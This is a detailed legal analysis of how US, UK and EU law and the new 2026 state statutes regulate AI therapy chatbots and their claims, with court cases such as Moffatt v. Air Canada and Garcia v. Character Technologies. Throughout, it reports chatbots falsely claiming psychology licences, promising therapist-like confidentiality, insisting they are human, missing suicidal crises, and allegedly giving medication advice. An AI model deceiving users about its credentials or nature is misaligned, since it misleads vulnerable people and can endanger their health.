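Unlike American law, the directive does not make it illegal merely to advertise without evidence. But authorities can require a company to prove a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the proof is inadequate. Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices the right to seek remedies themselves, such as compensation. The FTC Act gives consumers no such right.

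UPC Magyarország, a Hungarian cable company, gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and as a result he paid for two services at once. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice, even though it affected only one person and the company had not meant to deceive him. A regulator could use the same reasoning against a company whose chatbot told one user that it was a licensed psychologist. The company could still argue that a model's unplanned reply isn't the company's own statement, an argument the court did not consider.

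Britain has similar rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software as a product, whether downloaded or used online. The harm it covers includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. An app already on sale would stay under the older law, but a substantial change, possibly including a new language model, could bring it under the new one.

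A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the company presented it. A company that calls its chatbot a therapist therefore makes it easier to argue that the chatbot should have recognised a suicidal crisis. The company can't exclude liability in its terms of service. Courts can order it to disclose evidence such as conversation logs, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A company that sold a medical device as a wellness app could face this presumption.

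The claimant still has to prove that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult with depression, which can get worse for many reasons, but courts may presume causation if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. Britain has not adopted the directive, and it is unclear whether its Consumer Protection Act 1987, written with physical goods in mind, covers downloaded software.

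### The example app in three systems

The table covers device law only. It assumes that the company built the chatbot to match its claims.

| Statement | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps you feel calmer" | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| "Eases anxiety with CBT techniques" | Probably a device | Probably a device, likely Class I | Probably a device, likely Class IIa or above |
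| "Clinically proven to reduce depression" | A device that needs authorisation | A device, likely Class I | A device, likely Class IIa or above, and possibly Class III |
| "Your AI therapist" | Depends on the other claims and the design | Depends on the other claims and what the app does | Depends mainly on the maker's other claims |
| "I am a licensed psychologist" (in chat) | Weak evidence of a medical purpose | Weak evidence of a medical purpose | Very weak evidence, since the company did not supply the sentence as product information |

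A company making the anxiety claim has one possible way to avoid FDA enforcement in the United States. Guerrieri gives the example of an app that offers people with diagnosed anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to maintain their coping skills. The FDA regards this app as a device but chooses not to enforce the device rules against it. A company that replaced its chatbot with a short daily exercise might be treated the same way. One that kept the chatbot and had it lead users through a course of treatment would be much closer to computerised therapy for psychiatric disorders, which Guerrieri gives as an example of a regulated product.

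Even if a company has met the device rules in Europe, its claim that a product is "clinically proven to reduce depression" could still be misleading. EU consumer law expressly covers misleading accounts of test results, and neither a Class I declaration nor a notified body's certificate establishes that an advertisement describes the evidence fairly.

British law does not protect the words "therapist" and "psychologist" by themselves, although it does protect titles such as "clinical psychologist" and "registered psychologist". Calling a product "your AI therapist" is therefore less likely to break rules on professional titles in Britain than in Nevada or Illinois. A chatbot's statement that "I am a licensed psychologist" could still be a misleading claim about qualifications under British or EU consumer law, whether or not the title is protected.

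## The 2026 state laws and the challenges to them

In the first half of 2026, seven more states passed laws on AI therapy. Some restrict only what a company may claim, and others also ban the service. News reports often don't distinguish the two. Ruder lists Colorado and Tennessee as banning AI therapy chatbots, but their new laws don't forbid companies to sell them. Going by the statutes, five states ban the service: Illinois and Nevada since 2025, and now Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island.

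| State | What a company may not do | In force | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Present an AI as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 | The state and consumers |
| Colorado | Claim or imply that an AI provides psychotherapy or equals a licensed professional | 12 August 2026 | Attorney general |
| Idaho and Nebraska | Deliberately make a chatbot state that it is designed for professional mental health care | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general |
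| Maine | Offer or advertise therapy without a licensed professional | July 2026 | The state, and probably consumers |
| Vermont | Offer or advertise mental health services without a professional | 17 June 2026 | Attorney general and consumers |
| Rhode Island | Offer or advertise therapy without a licensed professional | 22 June 2026 | Executive Office of Health and Human Services |

### Tennessee, Idaho and Nebraska

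Under Tennessee's law, nobody who develops or deploys an AI system may tell the public, in advertising or otherwise, that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). An older statute defines that term as psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers and similar professionals, with a state licence if their profession needs one. No software has such a licence, so it is always false to say that an AI is a qualified professional. "Able to act as" is harder to interpret, because a company could truthfully say that its chatbot does some of what a counsellor does.

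A violation counts as a deceptive practice under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act and carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000. Consumers can also sue under the Act, but generally only if they have lost money or something else of value. A subscriber could seek to recover the subscription price, but someone who was misled by a free chatbot would find it harder to sue.

Tennessee's law may not cover what a chatbot says about itself, because the enacted text applies only when the company advertises or represents the system as a professional. The bill as introduced made it an offence to deploy a system that advertises or represents itself as a professional, and the Tennessee Department of Health's *2026 Legislative Wrap* (2026) still carries a summary of that version. An injured user could argue that the company speaks through its chatbot, but the enacted phrase "to the public" describes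 an advertisement better than a private conversation.

At a Senate hearing, Senator Bo Watson worried that the words "develops or deploys" would make AI developers liable and stifle innovation. The worry seems overstated, because a developer that supplies a language model to a therapy app breaks this law only if it makes the forbidden claim itself.

The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) and the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) share almost the same, much weaker rule. A company may not "knowingly and intentionally" cause or program its chatbot to state explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. The rule doesn't cover the company's own advertisements, implied claims, or a licence that the model invents unprompted. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes the Idaho and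 Tennessee laws together as stopping chatbots from representing themselves as qualified professionals, which makes Idaho's law sound stricter than it is.

Both laws also exclude chatbots designed for "a narrow and discrete topic". The maker of a therapy app that discusses only mental health could argue that the law doesn't apply to it, in which case the rule would not cover the products most likely to make the claim. Idaho's separate exclusion for video-game chatbots is some evidence against that reading. It applies only if the chatbots don't discuss mental health, so the legislators apparently wanted those conversations covered.

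Penalties start at $1,000 per violation and stop at $500,000 per company. Neither law lets individuals sue.

### Colorado's rule on outputs

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) restricts AI therapy services only when a licensed professional is using the AI. A therapist may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with clients unless the therapist takes part live, and reading the conversation afterwards is not enough. For everyone else, the law limits only the claims they make. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) therefore wrongly describes the law as prohibiting therapy chatbots.

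The limits on claims are broad, though, and cover an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs." A company may not use any of these to represent that the system provides psychotherapy, or to imply that a licensed psychotherapist provides or endorses the output or that the output is equivalent to a psychotherapist's services. It also may not lead users to believe that their data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality, a promise the characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform made to the Consumer Federation's testers.

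Because the rule explicitly mentions outputs, it addresses false statements in chat more directly than any of the other new therapy laws, and the state doesn't have to show that the company knew about them. A company could argue that it didn't "use" a phrase its model made up, but accepting that argument would leave the word "outputs" with very little effect.

The exemptions are badly drafted. None of these limits apply to journalling, coaching, self-help and other wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders, if they clearly disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care. Read literally, the exemptions would let a journalling app with that notice call itself a therapist. A court could avoid this result by taking that title as evidence that the app treats disorders.

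Another exemption covers products that the FDA has authorised, or has chosen not to actively regulate, for delivering behavioural health interventions. But to qualify, they too must not diagnose or treat mental disorders. The FDA cleared Rejoyn to treat symptoms of depression, so a product like it would seem not to qualify.

### Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island

These three states follow the Illinois model, in which nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a professional conducts it.

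Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 13 April 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act bans therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides the services. It adds provisions to seven parts of the state's professional licensing law and one to its commercial law. The law firm Orrick says a violation may also breach the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act. Orrick gives the effective date as 14 July, but Becker's gives it as 29 July.

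The Vermont House first passed a bill aimed at services that "represent artificial intelligence as providing" diagnosis, treatment or therapeutic communication. A company might have complied with that version by changing how it described its product. The final text, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), bans the service itself unless a mental health professional provides it or it is part of an approved study.

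The final version also dropped an exception for self-help resources, so a self-help app has to rely on the definition of mental health services to fall outside the ban. The definition covers services that diagnose, treat or address someone's mental or behavioural health through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is the final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment, and much of the ban's practical effect depends on whether chatbots make such decisions. The company behind a chatbot that comforts people with depression and suggests exercises could argue that the chatbot communicates but never makes a final determination. The state would answer that choosing an exercise for a depressed user is selecting a treatment.

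Vermont treats violations as breaches of its Consumer Protection Act and gives private parties the same rights they have under that Act. A user who sued over an illegal therapy chatbot could therefore rely on the ban without showing that the company lied, but would still need to meet the Act's conditions for private suits. The state's AI advisory council must report by 15 January 2027 on how mental health professionals should use AI, so the legislature may revisit that part of the law soon.

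Rhode Island's ban uses a narrower definition of therapy than Illinois's. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) defines therapy as services to diagnose or treat someone's mental or behavioural health, while the Illinois definition also includes services to "improve" it. A meditation app is therefore much less likely to be covered in Rhode Island. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy.

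Rhode Island's Act authorises a state office to investigate violations and write rules, but it sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. Unless the new rules or an older statute provide a penalty, a company that openly sold AI therapy in the state might be investigated but not fined.

The Rhode Island Act took effect on 22 June 2026, the day it passed, because its text makes it effective "upon passage". Becker's gives the date as 1 January 2027, probably by confusing the Act with a companion chatbot law signed at about the same time. *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, gives 22 June for the therapy law and 1 January 2027 for the chatbot law.

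Rhode Island also gives therapists more freedom to use AI. A professional may let AI communicate therapeutically with a patient if the professional and patient have an established treatment relationship and the patient consents, but the AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions. This might allow a patient to practise exercises with a chatbot between appointments, which Illinois and Nevada would probably forbid.

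Two of these states also avoid the conflict with the FDA that Nevada's law could create. Rhode Island exempts any AI tool that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. Vermont lets professionals use authorised products that they prescribe or recommend to patients. For now, these provisions help only fixed apps such as Rejoyn.

### California's split decision

California addressed false credentials before the seven states did. AB 489, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. California already prohibited unlicensed people from using words that imply a health care licence. AB 489 applies those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI, and it covers how a product works as well as how the company advertises it. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The licensing boards enforce the law. Each use of a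 prohibited term is a separate violation, whereas Illinois, Nevada and Utah left open how to count violations.

State senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 903, would have gone further by banning the advertising of chatbots as therapy tools and requiring professional oversight, according to KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers Push To Regulate AI 'Therapists'* (2026). Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026) reports that Padilla wanted to let AI support clinicians and handle administration but not practise psychotherapy. Newsom vetoed SB 903 and signed a separate bill, AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

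After the veto, California, the most populous state, has a strong rule against false claims to hold a licence but no AI-specific ban on therapy chatbots. A company there can sell a chatbot that discusses depression, subject to the older laws on unlicensed practice, advertising and medical devices, but it must prevent the chatbot from claiming to be a psychologist.

### Companion chatbot laws

Therapy laws mostly don't cover products that never mention therapy. States have written separate laws for companion chatbots, and these usually apply however the company markets the product. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI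 chatbots* (2026) describes stricter duties. From 2027, a companion chatbot there must tell users at the start of each session, and at least every three hours, that it isn't human. It must refer them to a crisis service as soon as it detects suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves or others.

Idaho and Nebraska require less. Chatbot companies must adopt a protocol that includes "reasonable efforts" to refer suicidal users to help, and only children must receive the notice every three hours, or a permanent notice instead. Both states' laws cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots.

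Rhode Island companies must also report to the attorney general each year how often their safety protocols were activated. BillTrack50 (2026) describes a Colorado chatbot law, signed in May, that has a similar reporting requirement and provides for the results to be published. These reports could provide data on real users, which audits with invented users can't. But activation counts leave out crises the chatbot failed to detect, so a company with poor detection could report reassuringly low numbers.

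### The example app under the new laws

The table covers only the new therapy laws. It applies when no professional conducts the sessions, the FDA hasn't cleared the app, and the company built the app to match its claims.

| Statement | Tennessee | Idaho and Nebraska, from July 2027 | Colorado | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps you feel calmer" | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| "Eases anxiety with CBT techniques" | Probably legal | Legal | Risky if "anxiety" means a disorder | Probably illegal if "anxiety" means a disorder |
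| "Clinically proven to reduce depression" | Probably legal | Legal | Risky, as it may imply psychotherapy | Illegal, even if true |
| "Your AI therapist" | Probably illegal | Legal in an advertisement | Probably illegal | Illegal |
| "I am a licensed psychologist" (in chat) | Unclear | Legal unless the company intended it | Probably illegal | Strong evidence that the app purports to offer therapy |

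Maine would probably treat the statements much as Rhode Island does. Vermont might too, if its courts don't read "therapeutic decisions" narrowly.

### Free speech and advertising

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have sued to overturn any of these therapy laws. Companies that sell therapy apps have good reason to hesitate, because to challenge a ban on AI therapy they would normally have to tell the court that they want to provide it. The FDA could use that statement as evidence that the product is a medical device. A therapist who wants to use AI with clients, or a patient who wants to talk to a chatbot, could sue with less risk.

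The obvious ground for a challenge is the First Amendment. Courts protect commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a sale, less than most other speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court set out the usual test. A state may ban an advertisement that is misleading or promotes something illegal. If the advertisement is truthful and the product is lawful, the state must have a substantial interest in restricting it, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

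A ban on claiming a non-existent licence easily survives First Amendment review when the claim appears in an advertisement. The same claim in a chat may not count as commercial speech, because it doesn't propose a sale. The First Amendment does protect some lies, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. But the main opinion treated lies told to get money or something else of value differently, and a chatbot's false claim to a licence may fall into that category because it helps the chatbot's maker keep a subscriber.

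States will find it harder to defend restrictions on truthful claims. If a large trial found a chatbot as effective as human therapists for mild depression, Colorado would still forbid the company to imply that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The company would argue that the claim is true and that a notice explaining the trial's limits would protect consumers just as well. Colorado would probably have trouble explaining why it needs to ban the claim. Tennessee is in a better position, because an AI without a licence is not a qualified mental health professional, however well it performs.

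States that ban AI therapy, such as Illinois, can also forbid truthful advertisements for it because selling the service is illegal there. If a court struck down Illinois's ban, the state would have to defend its advertising rule separately.

### *Chiles v. Salazar* and the therapeutic conversation

Talk therapy consists of speech, so a ban on it needs a different defence. For years some lower courts gave less protection to "professional speech", the advice professionals give clients. The Supreme Court declined to recognise that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in pregnancy centres, but it still allowed states to regulate professional conduct even when a rule incidentally affects speech. Under malpractice law, for instance, a surgeon can be liable for failing to explain the risks of an operation.

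The issue in *Chiles v. Salazar* was whether talk therapy counts as speech or conduct. Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, sued. The federal appeals court treated her therapy as conduct and applied a lenient test. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the lower courts should have applied a much stricter test. As applied to Chiles, the law regulated speech based on viewpoint, because it allowed counsellors to support a client's identity or transition but not to help a client who wanted to change.

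The decision helps a company challenging an AI therapy ban, because a state can no longer win just by calling the conversation "treatment". But the bans differ from the Colorado law. Illinois, for example, restricts who or what may conduct therapy, without favoring one opinion about depression over another. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law which restricted the content of therapy without taking sides would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, thought states could regulate medical treatment even when it consists of words.

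Older rulings on licensing also favour the states. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld California's licensing of psychologists against a challenge by psychoanalysts. In 2025 another held that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice restricted speech but had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The ban had stopped a non-profit from training volunteers to advise people sued over debts. The 2000 ruling may be less reliable after *Chiles*, because it treated psychoanalysis largely as treatment.

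The company's best reply is that a licensing rule lets would-be psychologists speak once they have studied, passed an exam and got a licence, but completely bans therapy by chatbot, because a chatbot can't get a licence. Under a strict test, the company could also cite Utah, which regulates therapy chatbots without banning them, as proof that a state can protect patients with less restriction. Illinois would answer with the audits in which models missed suicidal crises and the trials that depended on human monitoring. That evidence justifies regulation, but it less clearly justifies a complete ban.

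Courts would also have to decide whose speech is at stake. In 2025, at an early stage of the *Garcia* case, a federal judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If it isn't, the bans on conversation would be much easier to defend, though a user could still claim a right to receive information.

I think a ban on false claims is much more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on conversations. Rules such as AB 489, which prohibit false claims to hold a licence, are the strongest. Illinois's ban is the most vulnerable if a court reads "improve" literally, because the state would then be restricting ordinary supportive talk that doesn't involve a disorder.

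### The December 2025 executive order

The Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national AI policy. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

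The order doesn't cancel any state law. A president can't do that without authority from the Constitution or Congress, so the therapy laws remain in force unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them. The task force could argue that a state is unlawfully regulating interstate commerce. But states have long decided who may treat people within their borders, and the new laws apply to local and out-of-state companies alike. The financial threat may have more effect than the lawsuits, especially in rural states such as Maine and Vermont.

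The order also directed the FTC to issue, within 90 days, a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a state that makes a model distort a true answer forces the company to deceive its customers. The FTC's July 2026 draft statement is about political bias.

The theory is a weak argument against laws on therapy claims. California's ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed psychologists makes their output more truthful. The theory might apply slightly better to a ban on the service itself, if the ban caused a company to suppress accurate advice about panic attacks, but refusing to answer isn't deception. The FTC Act also contains no general provision displacing state consumer protection law, an agency's policy statement can't add one, and courts have let the two operate side by side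 for decades.

### Congress

Congress could override these laws but has been reluctant to. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add similar language to that year's defence bill also failed, shortly before Trump signed the order. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would override burdensome state AI rules. No such law appears to have passed by early December 2026.

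The effect on therapy chatbots would depend on the details of any eventual federal law. The White House proposed leaving states free to enforce general laws, including those against fraud and those protecting consumers and children. A state could then still use its ordinary consumer protection statute against "clinically proven to reduce depression", and perhaps its old licensing law against "I am a licensed psychologist". Statutes written specifically for AI would be more likely to be overridden. Vermont and Tennessee might argue that theirs are consumer protection laws, since each treats a violation as a breach of the state's general consumer protection statute. But both single out AI by name, and Congress could decide to override laws that do so.

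## Private lawsuits over misrepresentation and harm, 2024 to 2026

Even if Congress overrode the AI therapy laws, injured users could probably still sue under older law on fraud, negligence and defective products. Families and users have brought many such suits since 2024, and some accuse a chatbot of posing as a therapist. Plaintiffs have mostly relied on claims other than fraud, though fraud seems the natural claim when a chatbot falsely claims to have a psychology licence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, lists product liability, negligence, unfair competition and negligent undertaking, but not fraud. The main obstacle to a fraud claim is proving what the company knew.

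### The elements of fraud

The wording varies by state, but a user who sues for fraud generally has to prove five things:

- a false statement of fact
- that the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true
- that the speaker meant the user to rely on it
- that the user did rely on it, with justification
- that relying on it caused harm

A chatbot's claim to hold a psychology licence is a statement of fact, because a court can check it against a state register. A company has a better chance of defending "your AI therapist" as puffery, or obvious exaggeration. In *Cook, Perkiss & Liehe* (1990), a federal appeals court treated as puffery an ad suggesting that a debt collection agency did the same work as lawyers for less money. A therapy company could cite that case, but a business can judge a debt collector's results more easily than a depressed person can judge therapy. "Clinically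 proven" isn't puffery, because it means that specific evidence exists.

The rule on knowledge in fraud goes back to an English case, *Derry v. Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power, wrongly assuming that it would get the official consent it needed. The House of Lords found no fraud because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote, however careless they had been. American courts mostly follow this rule, but they also find fraud when people say their belief has a basis that they know it lacks. A founder who sincerely thinks an app relieves depression could therefore commit fraud by writing "clinically proven" while knowing that nobody has run a trial.

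Knowledge is harder to prove when a model makes up "I am a licensed psychologist", because nobody at the company had thought about that sentence before it appeared. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees and agents know, but under agency law, a computer program is a tool, not an agent. The user therefore has to find a person who knew, such as an engineer who wrote hidden instructions telling the model to present itself as a psychologist, or a manager who read complaints about invented licences and left the character running. The Consumer Federation of America's June 2025 complaint gave Character.AI and Meta notice of invented licences.

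A court would probably want evidence that the company knew about false licence claims in particular, because a broader test would turn almost any wrong answer into fraud. Under such a test, a user could argue that releasing any language model is reckless, since every developer knows that these models make things up.

Intent is a little easier to prove, because a plaintiff generally needs to show only that the speaker had reason to expect the listener to act on the statement. A company that builds a therapist character has good reason to expect users to act on the character's statements, and it can deny this less plausibly than the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can.

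A user can rely on a chatbot's claim to be licensed without looking up the licence number, but not if the claim is obviously false. The traditional example is a buyer who looks at a one-eyed horse and accepts the seller's word that it is sound. A chatbot company would argue that the "AI" label at the top of the screen is as easy to see as the missing eye. But courts consider the particular listener, and a child or someone with psychosis may miss what an ordinary adult would notice. A user who asked the chatbot to play a psychologist in a story has a much weaker case because they knew the licence was fictional.

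Causation can be hard to prove even when the lie is plain. Suppose a user with depression believes the chatbot, cancels an appointment with a real psychologist and doesn't recover, and that 45 of every 100 similar patients recover with treatment and 25 recover without it. Of the 75 who don't recover without treatment, about 20, or 27%, would have recovered with it. Civil courts normally require proof that the lie more likely than not caused the harm, so these hypothetical figures alone wouldn't be enough. The user could strengthen the case with individual evidence, such as a good response to past therapy. In medical malpractice cases, some states also compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery.

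A user who proves fraud can often win punitive damages as well as compensation. But liability insurers usually don't cover deliberate wrongdoing, so someone suing a small app company may collect more by proving negligence.

### *Moffatt* and the company's responsibility for its chatbot

Negligent misrepresentation avoids the problem of knowledge, because carelessness is enough. The best-known chatbot case of this kind was against an airline.

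Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. According to Air Canada's chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if they had already travelled, but the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

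British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, heard *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

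The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but lost that argument because it hadn't given the tribunal a copy of them. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision has limited authority, and American courts don't have to follow it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal academics that it was a low-level ruling and "only rather superficially analyzed". In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) considers it an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools.

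But Rivers's reasoning fits a false licence claim quite well. The maker of a therapy app knows whether a licensed psychologist is answering its users, just as Air Canada knew its own refund policy. The reasoning fits wrong advice about panic attacks less well, because that advice isn't a statement about the company's own service. Moffatt also hadn't asked the chatbot to play a role.

In the United States, many states limit negligent misrepresentation claims to money lost through bad business information, and apply a separate rule if false information leads to physical injury. A California statute addresses part of Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, a company in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm had another cause or was unforeseeable.

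### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the company's technology. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024. On the app, he had mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to one described as a "licensed CBT therapist". A human therapist who didn't know about the app had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder.

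In January 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, according to court papers cited in Garcia's testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025). In May, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) continue. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether anyone had deceived Sewell.

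#### The consumer-statute claim

A claim under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act requires a deceptive or unfair act, causation and actual damages. Because Garcia's claim resembled fraud, she had to describe the deception in detail, including the exact statements, when and where they appeared, and who was responsible for them. Conway thought Garcia had done so by citing characters that insisted they were real people and others, with labels such as "Psychologist", that advertised expertise in cognitive behavioral therapy.

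Conway let the claim continue because the plaintiffs had alleged that Sewell thought the characters were real, which linked his injury to the company's decision to make its characters seem human. They hadn't specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters were licensed, so the ruling gives less support to a lawsuit about fake therapists than it first appears to. A user who sues over an invented licence would be wise to allege clearly that they believed the therapist character was licensed.

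Florida's statute also excludes claims for personal injury or death, a limit the order doesn't discuss. Under the statute, Garcia might have recovered little more than the price of Sewell's subscription, $9.99 a month.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that labels like "Therapist" sounded more like gameplay than the marketing of licensed services. This is a good objection when an adult has written the character or chosen it for a story, but it is weaker when a user asks whether the character is a real person and the chatbot insists that it is, because asking is one of the best ways for a user to find out whether the chatbot is still playing a role.

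#### Product liability, warnings and duty

Garcia's product liability claims didn't require a false statement. American courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, so Conway distinguished the design of the app from what its characters expressed. Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas in the conversations. Under this approach, a character's claim to be a licensed psychologist would probably count as expression, but the lack of a filter to block such claims might count as a design defect. Goldman considers the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

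The company also argued that Garcia hadn't shown that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's technology. Conway didn't require such allegations so early in the case. But under Florida law, a plaintiff who ignored a product's warning label or already knew the risk can't win a claim that the warning was inadequate. A prominent warning could therefore defeat such a claim even if, under FTC law, it failed to correct a misleading ad.

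Florida law usually imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has taken that person into its custody and control. Conway instead found a basis for a duty in the defendants' release of a product with a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Makers of therapy apps would struggle to deny that some of their users are at risk of suicide.

She also allowed claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. Goldman worries that the component theory could make any company that supplies a language model liable for what other companies build with it. But Garcia had alleged much closer involvement than renting out a model. She claimed that engineers had first built the underlying technology at Google, and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

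#### Speech and the settlement

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier cases blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words assembled by a model express anything.

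Goldman replied that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the harder question is who is speaking. He is probably right about the first point, though the First Amendment wouldn't protect an advertisement that falsely claims a licence.

No appeals court ruled on these questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, without disclosing the terms. Plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order, but it is one trial judge's preliminary view.

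### Section 230, terms of service and disclaimers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. Conway did not rule on Section 230 in the order.

Section 230 probably doesn't cover a chatbot's own replies. The statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and a company that trains and runs a model helps create what the model writes. During a February 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law wouldn't protect AI-generated content, but the Court didn't decide the point.

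Character.AI has a stronger section 230 defence for text that users write. If a user gives a character the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist", section 230 may protect the company from liability for displaying it. But the company's own model writes the character's replies, and in the Consumer Federation's test it invented a licence for a character described as unlicensed.

Companies could also find it awkward to combine section 230 and First Amendment defenses. Goldman notes that Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, which let it avoid saying whether it was publishing anything. A company that claimed the speech as its own would find it harder to argue later that someone else had provided it.

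Terms of service often require users to take disputes to arbitration, limit what they can recover, and state that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice. But minors can generally disaffirm, or cancel, their contracts, and Garcia disaffirmed any agreement Sewell had made. California courts also won't enforce a term that excuses a company from its own fraud or violation of law.

A disclaimer is more likely to protect a company if users see it. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist soon realised the story was false. People in a mental health crisis may be much less able to question a chatbot's answers.

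### Suits over unlicensed advice

Several plaintiffs have alleged that ChatGPT did a health professional's work without a licence. This claim does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI lied, because it depends on what the chatbot did rather than what the company promised.

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports on a suit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington. Rosenthal alleges that he was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. He claims that it helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He argues that this advice violated California law.

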